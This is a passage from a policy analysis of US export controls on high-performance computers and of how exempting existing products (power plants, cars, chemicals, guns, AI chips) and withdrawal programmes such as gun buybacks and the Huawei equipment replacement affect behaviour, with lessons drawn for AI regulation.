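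For the upper bound, the team reviewed records on about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the engineers. They asked for the least powerful computer that would do the job, and the answers were rather subjective. One group of research uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough to plan around, needed at least about 10,000. Many other uses needed less than 1,000. The computing power needed for basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for the policy, was already below the lower bound.

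In 1995, a workable limit lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so it recommended a review at least once a year.

### What the government did with the study

In January 1996 the Clinton administration set the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the study's range. For military buyers it chose 2,000, well below anything the study considered enforceable. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that officials could neither explain nor document that choice. Exporters now had to tell civilian buyers from military ones themselves, and in China they often lacked the information to do so.

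The administration did not announce another increase until July 1999. If the study's forecast was right, the civilian limit had been below the lower bound for about two years by then, and the new limit of 12,300 would soon be too low as well.

Hardware was easier to control than software in one respect, because officials could sometimes get a machine back. In 1997 they traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, and it was returned to the United States that November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules. It refused to send them back, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre.

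Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, applied the same method again and concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military uses needed fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that an enforceable limit would seriously delay. According to GAO, the study also favoured dealing with the upgrade problem by judging each machine by the highest speed it could reach rather than its speed at export.

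### The foreign availability test

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had *foreign availability* if hostile countries could get it without restriction from outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make a US export control ineffective. If the Commerce Department formally found that a product met this test, the act generally barred it from requiring an export licence, unless the President decided that national security demanded one.

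The government could also relax a control without running the test. Congress narrowed this freedom slightly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Before raising the computer limit, the President had to send Congress a report on how far foreign countries supplied computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The act did not require the report to reach any particular finding.

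GAO applied the test itself in 1998 and concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to third-tier countries from foreign sources. Only three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, and two of them said they had sold nothing to those countries. A German company had made a few such sales. Japan and Germany also had export controls similar to the American ones. As far as US officials could tell, China's own machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000.

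The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, and that the relevant question was whether a buyer could get the machine anywhere in the world. This difference explains much of the gap between GAO's 2,000 and the Stanford figure of 4,000 to 5,000. GAO counted computers that foreign companies would sell, while Goodman and colleagues also counted American computers that nobody could trace. Counting both seems better for deciding whether a limit can work, since a weapons laboratory can use a computer from any source. But it is also harder, because nobody keeps records of untraceable sales.

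### GAO's criticism and the replies

GAO accepted that computers were becoming harder to control, but it criticised the government for repeatedly raising the limit without finding out how this would affect national security. It also faulted the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers at particular speeds were uncontrollable, and for never estimating the cost of controlling them. Government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported machine. The study had also failed to assess how those countries used fast computers, although this was part of its assignment. Its principal author said the government's data were too poor for this.

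Fast computers probably mattered much more to some countries' weapons programmes than to others'. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, found that they would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on test explosions. A country making its first, simple weapon could manage with personal computers. The administration had not used this kind of information when it set the 1996 limits.

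The January 2002 increase shows the dispute most clearly. A coalition of computer companies had asked for it in a letter, and industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002. Such a server would run at close to 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new limit. GAO auditors contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing them (*Export Controls*, 2002). A Unisys official co-chaired the coalition. A market research firm had recorded no shipments of the servers in the first quarter. The Commerce Department had not run a foreign availability test because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally.

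After years of being too low, the limit was now higher than the computers on the market required. The legal procedure may have encouraged officials to set it that high. An increase could take effect only after a report to Congress and a notice period, originally six months, so officials had to set the limit for machines that companies had promised but not yet delivered.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but thought it missed the main point, that buyers could link ordinary computers together. GAO's own *Export Controls* of December 2000 had called the control system ineffective because people had used uncontrolled parts to build clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. GAO answered that clusters were slower for some jobs and difficult to run, and that a higher limit let hostile countries avoid these problems. An October 2001 Defense Department study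 also concluded that clusters did not match single machines, but other officials in the department thought clusters were already good enough to make the controls useless.

Both sides also cited the same statistic, that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. GAO took this to mean that the government was releasing nearly everything of military value and ought to study the consequences first. The State Department thought the figure weakened the case for the controls, because most of those uses had long been possible on machines that anyone could buy.

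The industry's broader argument was that if controls held back American companies, foreign rivals would take their sales, spend the profits on research and eventually overtake them, which would harm national security too. The trade figures give this only modest support. McLoughlin and Fergusson put all licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software to China in 2004 at $35 million, while American exports of computers and components came to $24 billion. But the first figure is small partly because the government had raised the limit so much, so it doesn't show what a strict limit would have cost.

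GAO was right that the analysis was missing and that the 2002 forecast was wrong, but it did not show that a lower limit would have kept much computing power from China or Russia.

### The new measure of 2006

By 2001 hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure. It did not account for a machine's memory or how quickly its processors could exchange data, and it worked badly for clusters. But Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 act, and officials said they could not drop it. When President Clinton left office in January 2001, he favoured ending the controls altogether but had kept them because of that law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

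In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted a new formula called *adjusted peak performance*. It counts only additions and multiplications of long (64-bit or larger) numbers, and gives extra weight to the specialised design of traditional supercomputers. The result is measured in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion such calculations per second. The United States adopted the formula on 24 April 2006, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

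The new formula distinguished supercomputers from common servers more accurately, but it also greatly relaxed the controls again. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too quickly for anyone to analyse every military use. The new limit was then raised in 2011, under a rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

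### When the lower bound passes the upper one

The policy can continue after the bounds cross. Suppose that untraceable machines improve from 5,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, which makes them fast enough for a military use that needs 7,000. The government can no longer deny anyone the computing power for that use. The upper bound then rises to the military use with the next-highest requirement, perhaps 10,000, and the government can set a new limit just below it.

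Goodman and colleagues expected this to happen repeatedly. The computing power needed for a particular problem doesn't grow, and often shrinks as software improves, while machines on general sale keep getting faster. They forecast that before 2000 the lower bound would pass both 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, the levels at which the two groups of military uses began.

The policy fails when no important use is left above the lower bound, because any limit is then either too low to enforce or too high to protect anything. Goodman and colleagues thought the government should in that case question whether to have controls at all. They expected faster machines to make new military uses possible, which would delay this. But they thought it could still happen if military engineers on tight budgets chose cheap, common computers for their most demanding work. It could also happen if manufacturers started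 building their largest systems from parts that anyone could buy, until the fastest machine in the world was only slightly faster than the fastest one nobody could control.

By 2002 the administration was using only half of the method. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the 190,000 MTOPS limit based on the market and what they believed they could control, not on the military uses of the computers they were releasing.

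An export limit can make a rival's work slower and more expensive, or prompt officials to look more closely at a sale, even when no one can identify a use that requires a computer faster than the limit. Goodman and colleagues thought the United States should also rely on other advantages, such as giving its own engineers early access to new machines and keeping their experience at home. The President's 2006 report also aimed to preserve an American lead, and proposed to do so by controlling only the most advanced and least widely available computers.

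## How does exempting existing products change what people do?

Limits on computer exports applied to new sales but not to machines foreign buyers already had. Many safety and pollution rules also exempt what already exists. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, finds such exemptions throughout US law, in rules on air, water, waste, cars, workplaces and buildings.

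The usual reasons for exempting existing products are cost and fairness. Pollution equipment is often cheaper to include in a new factory than to add to an old one, and many people think it unfair to change the rules halfway through. Stavins thinks politics matters at least as much, because existing companies lobby and future competitors aren't yet there to oppose them. An exemption can leave existing companies better off than no rule at all, because new competitors have to pay costs that existing companies avoid.

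An exemption makes old products more valuable, so owners keep them longer. Before the cut-off date, makers and buyers also rush to produce or acquire products that will qualify.

### Old cars and new emission standards

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that a stricter emission standard for new cars could make the air dirtier for several years. The standard raises the price of new cars, so some buyers look for used cars instead. Used cars then become more valuable, so owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped.

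Suppose an old car needs a $750 repair. It would be worth $800 in working order and $100 as scrap, so the repair adds only $700 of value and the owner scraps the car. If the new standard raises the car's value in working order to $900, the repair adds $800 and the owner pays for it.

This can outweigh the benefit of the standard when old cars are much dirtier than new ones. Imagine a town with 1,000 cars, where 100 owners would normally replace an old car this year. An old car emits 20 units of pollution a year and a new one emits 2. A new standard cuts a new car's emissions to 1 unit.

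| Case | Old cars | New cars | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new standard | 900 | 100 | 18,200 |
| New standard, same sales | 900 | 100 | 18,100 |
| New standard, 10 owners wait | 910 | 90 | 18,290 |

In this town the standard increases pollution in its first year if more than five of the 100 owners wait. Once the old cars wear out, the standard cuts the town's pollution from 2,000 units to 1,000.

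Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect for the US standards of 1981. He used data to estimate how strongly prices affected car sales and scrapping, then combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a car. According to Stavins, he found that new car sales would be 2 to 5 percent lower over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher than without the standards for the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start. By 1990 carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. Most of these figures are forecasts, because Gruenspecht published only a year after the standards took effect.

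Economists now call this the *Gruenspecht effect*. It is strongest for products that last a long time and improve quickly from one generation to the next. With cars it delayed the benefit by a few years, but the delay can be longer with power plants, which can run for half a century.

### New Source Review

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits for new power plants, and amendments in 1977 added a much stricter programme called *New Source Review*. A company building a large coal-fired boiler for a power plant now needed a permit and had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide its coal would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made major changes to them, although state rules still applied.

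The exemption was worth a lot of money. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. From 2002 to 2014, a permit for a new coal boiler took 16 months on average.

Congress didn't expect the exemption to matter for long. Lawmakers thought coal plants lasted about 30 years, and one senator predicted that most of those over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

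Lawmakers may have underestimated how long a boiler lasts. To isolate the effect of the exemption, Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply. They controlled for the boilers' characteristics, location, year and other sulfur rules, including state rules from a new dataset going back to 1970. The programme's requirements also varied with a boiler's size and use, which helped to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age.

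They found that an exempt boiler ran about 787 more hours a year and released about 2 pounds more sulfur dioxide per hour of operation for each megawatt of capacity. It was also 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, which is a large difference because only about 1.8 percent of boilers retired in an average year.

Bialek and colleagues estimate that without the exemption, the boilers they studied would have released 1.6 million tons less sulfur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million. They value the damage from that year's extra pollution at $65 billion. This rough figure is for the worst year and doesn't subtract what the owners saved by not installing scrubbers. The damage fell later as other rules became stricter, and the exemption had less effect in states that already had strict sulfur rules.

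The earlier studies that Stavins reviews consistently found that the exemption kept old plants open, but their evidence on pollution is less clear. One found that environmental rules raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent from 1969 to 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. New plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient by the 1970s, so an old plant in those years may not have been much dirtier than a new one. Another study, of several manufacturing industries from 1963 to 1992, found that companies built fewer new plants and kept otherwise unprofitable old ones open.

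The exemption even affected which plants a company used from day to day. Scrubbers were expensive to run, so when demand was low, companies had reason to cut back their new, clean plants and keep the old ones at full power, and a 1993 study found that they did.

### Chemicals under the 1976 law

The *Toxic Substances Control Act* of 1976 gave a similar exemption to the about 62,000 industrial chemicals already on the market. Companies could keep selling these without first showing that they were safe, but had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical.

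EPA could still restrict an existing chemical, but only if it showed that the risk was unreasonable and chose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not met this standard. After that, EPA largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under the act. The burden on new chemicals was fairly light, since companies usually didn't have to submit safety tests with their notices. The exemption's main effect was probably that nobody had to find out which old chemicals were dangerous.

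In 2016, Congress removed the law's requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome remedy and told the agency to review existing chemicals in order of priority, with deadlines. EPA must now ignore cost when it judges a chemical's risk, but it can consider cost when it chooses a remedy. It must also reach a decision on the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it.

In March 2024, EPA used its new powers to ban the last type of asbestos that companies still imported, 33 years after the court's decision. The reform ended the exemption in principle, but reviews are slow. The law requires EPA to have at least 20 high-priority reviews under way, and each takes about three years. At that minimum rate, EPA would need about 6,000 years to review the roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use. Most will never need a full review, but EPA may not recognize a chemical as a priority if nobody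 has studied it.

### Gun production before the 1994 ban

On 13 September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture, sale and possession of semi-automatic guns that the law called assault weapons, and of magazines that held more than ten rounds. Guns and magazines made before that day stayed legal. Congress had debated the ban during 1993 and 1994, so manufacturers had plenty of warning.

In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, Roth and Koper (1999) estimated production from figures that manufacturers gave the government. For comparison, they used cheap Lorcin and Davis pistols, which the ban did not cover.

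| Guns | Yearly average, 1989–93 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15 type rifles | 38,511 | 66,042 | +71% |
| Intratec pistols | 33,578 | 102,682 | +206% |
| All five groups of assault weapons | 91,137 | 203,578 | +123% |
| Lorcin and Davis pistols (not banned) | 282,603 | 184,139 | −35% |

In 1994 manufacturers made about 112,000 more assault weapons than in an average year, an increase larger than an average year's production. These figures include some legal variants of the banned models. A general rise in gun sales can't explain the increase, since production of the comparison pistols fell.

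Dealers and collectors expected the exempt guns to become valuable. Advertised prices of AR-15 type rifles at least doubled in the year before the ban, but fell to about their 1992 level afterwards and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Prices of the comparison pistols hardly changed. Roth and Koper attribute the fall to overproduction and to legal substitutes, which manufacturers could make by shortening the barrel of a banned gun by a few millimetres.

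The extra guns did not reach criminals immediately. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20 percent in 1995, while requests for all guns fell by 11 percent. Police don't trace every gun they seize, so these numbers are an imperfect measure of crime, but police in St. Louis and Boston also recovered fewer assault weapons. Roth and Koper think most of the extra guns were still with dealers and collectors, and they warned that theft and unrecorded sales could later bring these guns to criminals.

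Koper and Roth (2002) conclude in *The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* that a gun law's effect on crime depends heavily on how the market reacts. The exemption was essential to the reaction in 1994, because few people would have paid double for a rifle they expected to have to give up a few months later.

### Stockpiles of AI chips

Buyers of AI chips have behaved similarly. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training AI models. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits.

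Chinese companies expected the US government to restrict these chips too. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. In October, the US government announced limits that covered both chips. The following month, Tencent told investors that it had enough chips to develop its AI model for at least a couple more generations.

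The new rule affected the orders but not the chips that had already arrived. About $4 billion of the $5 billion in orders was for delivery in 2024. The government had planned to give exporters 30 days before the rule took effect, which would have allowed a last rush of shipments. Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that officials had instead applied the limits to its main AI chips immediately.

Stockpiling chips probably delays a restriction's effect on a company by only a few years, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them. Software is easier to release before a deadline. When Phil Zimmermann released PGP early, he needed no factory or warehouse, because other people could make all the later copies.

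### The case against relief

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that a change in the law is a business risk much like any other, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. He was disagreeing with the traditional view among lawyers that people who relied on the old rules deserve some protection when the rules change.

Kaplow explained the argument in 2003 by comparing legal change to floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from dry years while the government covers their losses from floods. Companies that expect an exemption will likewise invest too much in products that may turn out to be harmful.

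Suppose a company is thinking of spending $10 million on a product. There is a 60 percent chance that the product is safe and will earn $15 million. Otherwise the government will discover that it is harmful and ban it before it earns anything. The average return is $9 million, so the company should not invest. But if it expects existing products to be exempt, it expects to earn $15 million either way and will go ahead. It also has less reason to find out beforehand whether the product is safe.

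The argument depends on some conditions, which Kaplow stressed more in 2003. (He said that people had sometimes misread the 1986 article, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".)

- The new rule must be a good one. If it is a mistake, discouraging investment in advance only adds to the harm.
- Companies must have some idea of what relief to expect, and the government must be consistent about it.
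- Companies must be free to act on what they expect. An electricity company that regulators have told to build a certain plant can't prepare for a later rule by building a different one.
- Somebody must be able to bear the risk. Large companies with many shareholders usually can, but a family with one house may not be able to.

The last condition is controversial. Shavell, in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, points out that insurance against legal change is mostly unavailable, because one new law causes losses for many companies at once. He concludes that new rules should generally be somewhat milder than they would be if insurance were available.

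Kaplow also thinks some rules should apply retroactively. If a product was dangerous all along, making the company pay for past harm gives other companies a reason to investigate their own products early. If the product became harmful only because circumstances changed, the rule should apply only from the time of the change.

### When an exemption is efficient

Shavell backs up his example of the old smoke scrubber with a calculation. Suppose a factory has a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7 percent, and an accident would cost $700,000. A better device costs $20,000 and would reduce the risk to 5 percent. Replacing the old device would prevent $14,000 of expected harm, which is less than the new device costs, so the factory should keep the old one.

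The answer changes if the danger turns out to be greater. If an accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4 percent, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so the government should require it. But if fitting the device also meant $8,000 of building work, the total cost would be $30,000 and an exemption would be better again.

This reasoning works for precautions that last, and for rules that tell companies what precautions to take. It does not work if companies have to pay for all the harm they cause, because they would then do the calculation themselves and relief would only make them less careful. Regulators also need a fairly good idea of the costs, which companies know better and have reason to exaggerate.

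Shavell thinks Kaplow's objection mostly doesn't apply when regulators already decide which device a factory installs, because the hope of a future exemption can't lead the factory to install a worse one. He admits that this hope could still affect choices regulators don't control, such as whether to enter the business.

Shavell's reply is much weaker when there was no earlier rule. A developer that trains an AI model before any safety standard applies can choose how much to test it, and may test less if it expects an exemption. If it took no precautions, there are also none worth keeping. Shavell accepts that the case for exemption then depends on how much more it costs to change an existing product than to design a new one properly.

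### Earlier cut-off dates

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to choose a cut-off date that has already passed when people learn of it. Massachusetts does roughly this for zoning, the local rules on what people may build where. As Shavell notes, a new zoning rule there exempts buildings and permits that predate the first published notice of its public hearing. A builder who reads the notice and hurries to get a permit is still bound by the new rule.

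The US programme to reduce acid rain used data from further back. Under a 1990 law, power plants needed a permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide they released, and the government gave existing plants many of these permits free. Bialek and colleagues explain that each plant's share depended on the fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987. A company therefore could not get more permits by burning more coal shortly before the law passed.

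There is little direct evidence on how well early cut-off dates work, because the studies of the gun ban had no similar ban with an earlier date for comparison. But the rush in 1994 depended on guns still qualifying for the exemption until the day the ban took effect, and an earlier date would have removed most of the reason to rush. The EU gave developers of general-purpose AI models a year's notice of their cut-off date.

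However, a government can rarely surprise everyone, because companies follow bills and rumours and may rush to release products before any official announcement. An early cutoff date also creates uncertainty, because a company that launches a product after the announcement doesn't know whether the rule will pass. Kaplow's argument suggests that this uncertainty is partly good, since the company has to take the possible rule into account.

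Kaplow warns against combining an exemption with a long delay. If a rule takes effect in two years and exempts everything that exists by then, companies have two years to build as much as they can under the old rules.

### Exemptions that expire

Shavell thinks the exemption for power plants should have had a time limit. Old plants cost more to maintain each year, while pollution equipment improves, so replacement becomes a better bargain. In his example, if the old safety device needed $9,000 of maintenance, the extra cost of the new $20,000 device would be only $11,000, less than the $14,000 of harm it would prevent. By contrast, a house too close to the road will be just as expensive to move in 30 years, so its exemption can reasonably last forever.

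Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, also argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives, and that fairness doesn't justify them. Congress had relied on old power plants wearing out rather than setting a time limit on their exemption, but this took much longer than it expected. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill in 1998 to make existing plants meet the standards for new ones within ten years. Congress did not pass it, so a time limit was never directly tested on these plants.

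A time limit may also be hard to enforce. By the time it expires, the owners have had years to organise, and they can threaten closures and job losses if the government doesn't extend it.

Another option is to make sure that owners don't lose money by retiring old products. Under the acid rain programme, companies kept receiving their free permits after closing a plant, so they had no reason to keep it open for the permits. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would give cleaner air than either the 1981 standards or no new standards.

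### Losing an exemption after a modification

Many exemptions end when the owner makes a large enough change. New Source Review applies to an old plant after a major modification that significantly increases its emissions, but not after routine maintenance. In many towns a building loses its exemption from zoning rules if the owner spends more than half its value on alterations.

Shavell's calculation shows why this can make sense. In the example, fitting a new safety device costs an extra $8,000. If the factory were going to close for renovation anyway, that extra cost might fall to $1,000. The device would then cost $23,000 in total and prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so the exemption should end.

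Owners may avoid useful improvements to keep the exemption. New Source Review made this worse by measuring a plant's yearly emissions. Suppose an upgrade reduces a plant's emissions per hour by 5 percent. The plant is now cheaper to run, so its owner runs it for 10 percent more hours, and its yearly emissions rise by 4.5 percent. The plant could therefore lose its exemption, even if total pollution in the region fell because dirtier plants ran less.

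The evidence that exempting existing products changes behavior is mixed. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal-fired power plants by the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, found some evidence that companies invested less in old plants when they risked losing their exemption from the stricter rules for new plants. But it found no discernible effect on how the plants operated.

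Loosening the rule has its own drawbacks. From 2002 the Bush administration let owners make more changes without losing the exemption, arguing that this would help the environment. Nash and Revesz agree that the looser rule encouraged some improvements that owners would otherwise have avoided. But it also discouraged others, and owners who can modernise old plants freely will keep them open even longer.

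For AI models, the main worry is that an exemption could discourage safety updates. If a significant change ends a model's exemption, its developer may delay fixing a dangerous flaw or make a smaller fix than it should. A law could say that safety updates never count as significant changes, but developers would then have a reason to describe other changes as safety updates, and regulators would have to check. Power companies and the EPA have spent decades in court over a similar distinction between routine maintenance and major modifications.

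## What does it take to withdraw products that people already own?

The 1994 US assault weapons ban let people keep the weapons they already had. After mass shootings, Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 banned certain semi-automatic guns, required owners to hand them in and paid for them. More recently, the US government has paid telephone companies to remove Chinese network equipment and has cut off updates to a Russian antivirus program.

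The table compares the results. Its gun figures come mostly from the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) and, for New Zealand, the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). The network figures come from the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States.

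| Withdrawal | Items withdrawn | Share of the total | Cost | Time | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, Australia | About 640,000 | 40–80% | A$304 million to owners, A$57 million to run | 12 months | Rough estimates; registers in some states |
| Guns, New Zealand | 61,332 | 26–100% | About NZ$120 million in compensation, up to NZ$35 million to run | 8 months | Rough estimates; records for one type |
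| Huawei and ZTE equipment, US | Everything in 53 of 126 projects | 42% of projects | $4.98 billion approved | Over 6 years, unfinished | Companies' own applications |
| Kaspersky software, US | Unknown | Unknown | No compensation | 3 months to the last update | No public count |

### Guns in Australia and New Zealand

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading or pump-action shotguns. They bought the banned guns back from owners for roughly A$500 each, in most states from October 1996 to September 1997. A one-year increase in the national health insurance levy paid for the buyback.

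Nobody knew how many banned guns there were in Australia, because some states had no register. Officials added up the states' estimates, which they admitted were uncertain, and arrived at 1.5 million. If that was right, the buyback recovered 43 percent. A July 1996 survey estimated that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun, but officials didn't trust it because many people did not yet understand the new law. The government therefore never set a target, and the Australian National Audit Office criticised it for this. In *Australia*, Reuter and Mouzos (2003) report estimates of the share recovered that range from 40 to 80 percent, depending on the assumed total.

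Victoria's register listed about 220,000 newly banned guns. People there handed in about 210,000, but owners had never registered a fifth of these. The other 168,000 were 76 percent of the banned guns on the register, although Reuter and Mouzos put the figure at about 70 percent. Some of the registered guns that people kept may have been legal, because farmers could keep certain types for their work.

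In response to the payments, people also handed in weapons that officials had not planned for, including machine guns and rocket launchers that were already illegal before 1996. Federal officials told the states that they would pay for these too, without checking whether the law allowed it. At least A$7.5 million went on items the law didn't cover, including about A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and Parliament had to pass a second law to authorise the spending. One Tasmanian dealer claimed and received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts.

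Queensland's first version of the law let owners take a gun off the register if it no longer worked. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these "inoperable" guns, which people then reassembled in other states. Otherwise, Australia was a good place for a buyback. It has no land borders, it imported almost all its new guns, and it banned imports of the types it was buying back, so owners could not easily replace the guns they gave up.

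After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019, New Zealand's Parliament banned some types of gun within four weeks. Police held 605 local collection events before the deadline of 20 December. By February 2020, people had handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply with the law.

New Zealand police had estimated that there were between 55,000 and 240,000 newly banned guns. The range was wide because the country had licensed gun owners rather than individual guns. Police started from a total of about 1.2 million guns and guessed that 5 to 20 percent of them were now illegal. An economics institute that reviewed the estimates thought better data would help only a little, because an owner could move a gun from one legal category to another by changing a part. The buyback may have collected anywhere from a quarter of the banned guns to nearly all of them,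 and the Office of the Auditor-General could not say whether it was good value.

The exception was military-style semi-automatics, which had required a special permit. Police had records of 15,037 of them. By February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, or 67 percent, and another 4,211 were going through an official process, such as an application to keep the gun for a permitted purpose. The often-quoted figure of 95 percent "accounted for" combines these two groups, so it includes guns that stayed with their owners. Police were following up the remaining 817.

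It is unclear how much these records helped. Owners with special permits had accepted stricter rules from the start, so they may have been more law-abiding than others. Just as many of the unrecorded guns may also have been handed in, but nobody could tell. The records did let police telephone permit holders and pursue the last few hundred guns one by one, which they could not do with owners they didn't know about. Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. In December 2019 a contractor made an unauthorised change to the buyback database, and one user opened the records of 436 people, some of which included bank details.

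A high recovery rate doesn't guarantee a large reduction in harm. Reuter and Mouzos describe the Australian guns as low-risk because criminals had seldom used those types. Homicides continued a slow decline that had begun earlier, and the share committed with guns fell sharply. There were no mass shootings in the next five years, but these had been too rare before the ban for their absence to be strong evidence that it worked.

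### Huawei and ZTE equipment

In March 2020 a new US law required the FCC to help smaller telephone and internet companies remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that Congress considered a threat to national security. Each company that applied for help listed its equipment and expected costs, so the government knew roughly how much of the equipment each applicant had.

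Congress had provided the FCC with $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026), the FCC could at first cover only about 39.5 percent of approved costs. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it repaid in September 2026 after an auction of radio frequencies.

With full funding, most companies got a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications. This count understates progress because it leaves out partly finished work. Still, the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims by late May, about 30 percent of the expected cost. It gave 26 companies more time in May, and *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports another four in June.

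Money was only part of the difficulty. About 35 percent of the companies that filed updates in spring 2026 had trouble getting replacement equipment, and fewer cited a lack of workers, bad weather or slow permits. A rural telephone company also has to keep its customers connected while it replaces its network, whereas a gun owner can hand over a rifle in an afternoon and go without it.

### Kaspersky software

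In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from providing antivirus software to Americans. New sales had to stop by 20 July and updates by 29 September. People who already had the program could legally keep using it.

Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so an old copy soon loses most of its value. Stopping updates also leaves anyone who does nothing poorly protected, and officials urged users to switch to something else. In September, Kaspersky used its software's remaining connection to the company to replace the program on many American customers' computers with another firm's product, UltraAV, which surprised some customers. The order had not required Kaspersky to delete anything.

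### A ban on sales but not on use

The FCC must approve most devices that use radio before anyone can sell them in the United States. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from several Chinese companies, including Huawei, but left its earlier approvals in place, so companies could go on importing older models.

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025), adopted in October, lets the agency forbid further imports and sales of a device it has already approved while leaving people free to use the ones they have. The agency could already revoke an approval entirely, but most industry groups opposed doing this widely because of the cost of replacing equipment. The FCC also considered waiting for the old models to become obsolete, but decided against it because shops were still selling devices that were years old.

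The FCC first used the new procedure on 26 June 2026, in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026). The order covers older equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, and devices with built-in Kaspersky software. Small dealers objected that they would be left with stock they couldn't sell, and one reported $500,000 worth of Hikvision products. The FCC replied that national security outweighed such losses. The ban took effect on 16 July, ten days after its official publication, because the agency feared that a longer delay would encourage importers to rush in more shipments.

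Under the ban, certain equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera counts as a threat only when it is used for purposes such as public safety or the security of government buildings. So a shop may still sell an approved Hikvision camera for someone's home. The FCC also suspended the ban on using such cameras to guard critical infrastructure, such as power stations, because a court had rejected its definition of that term.

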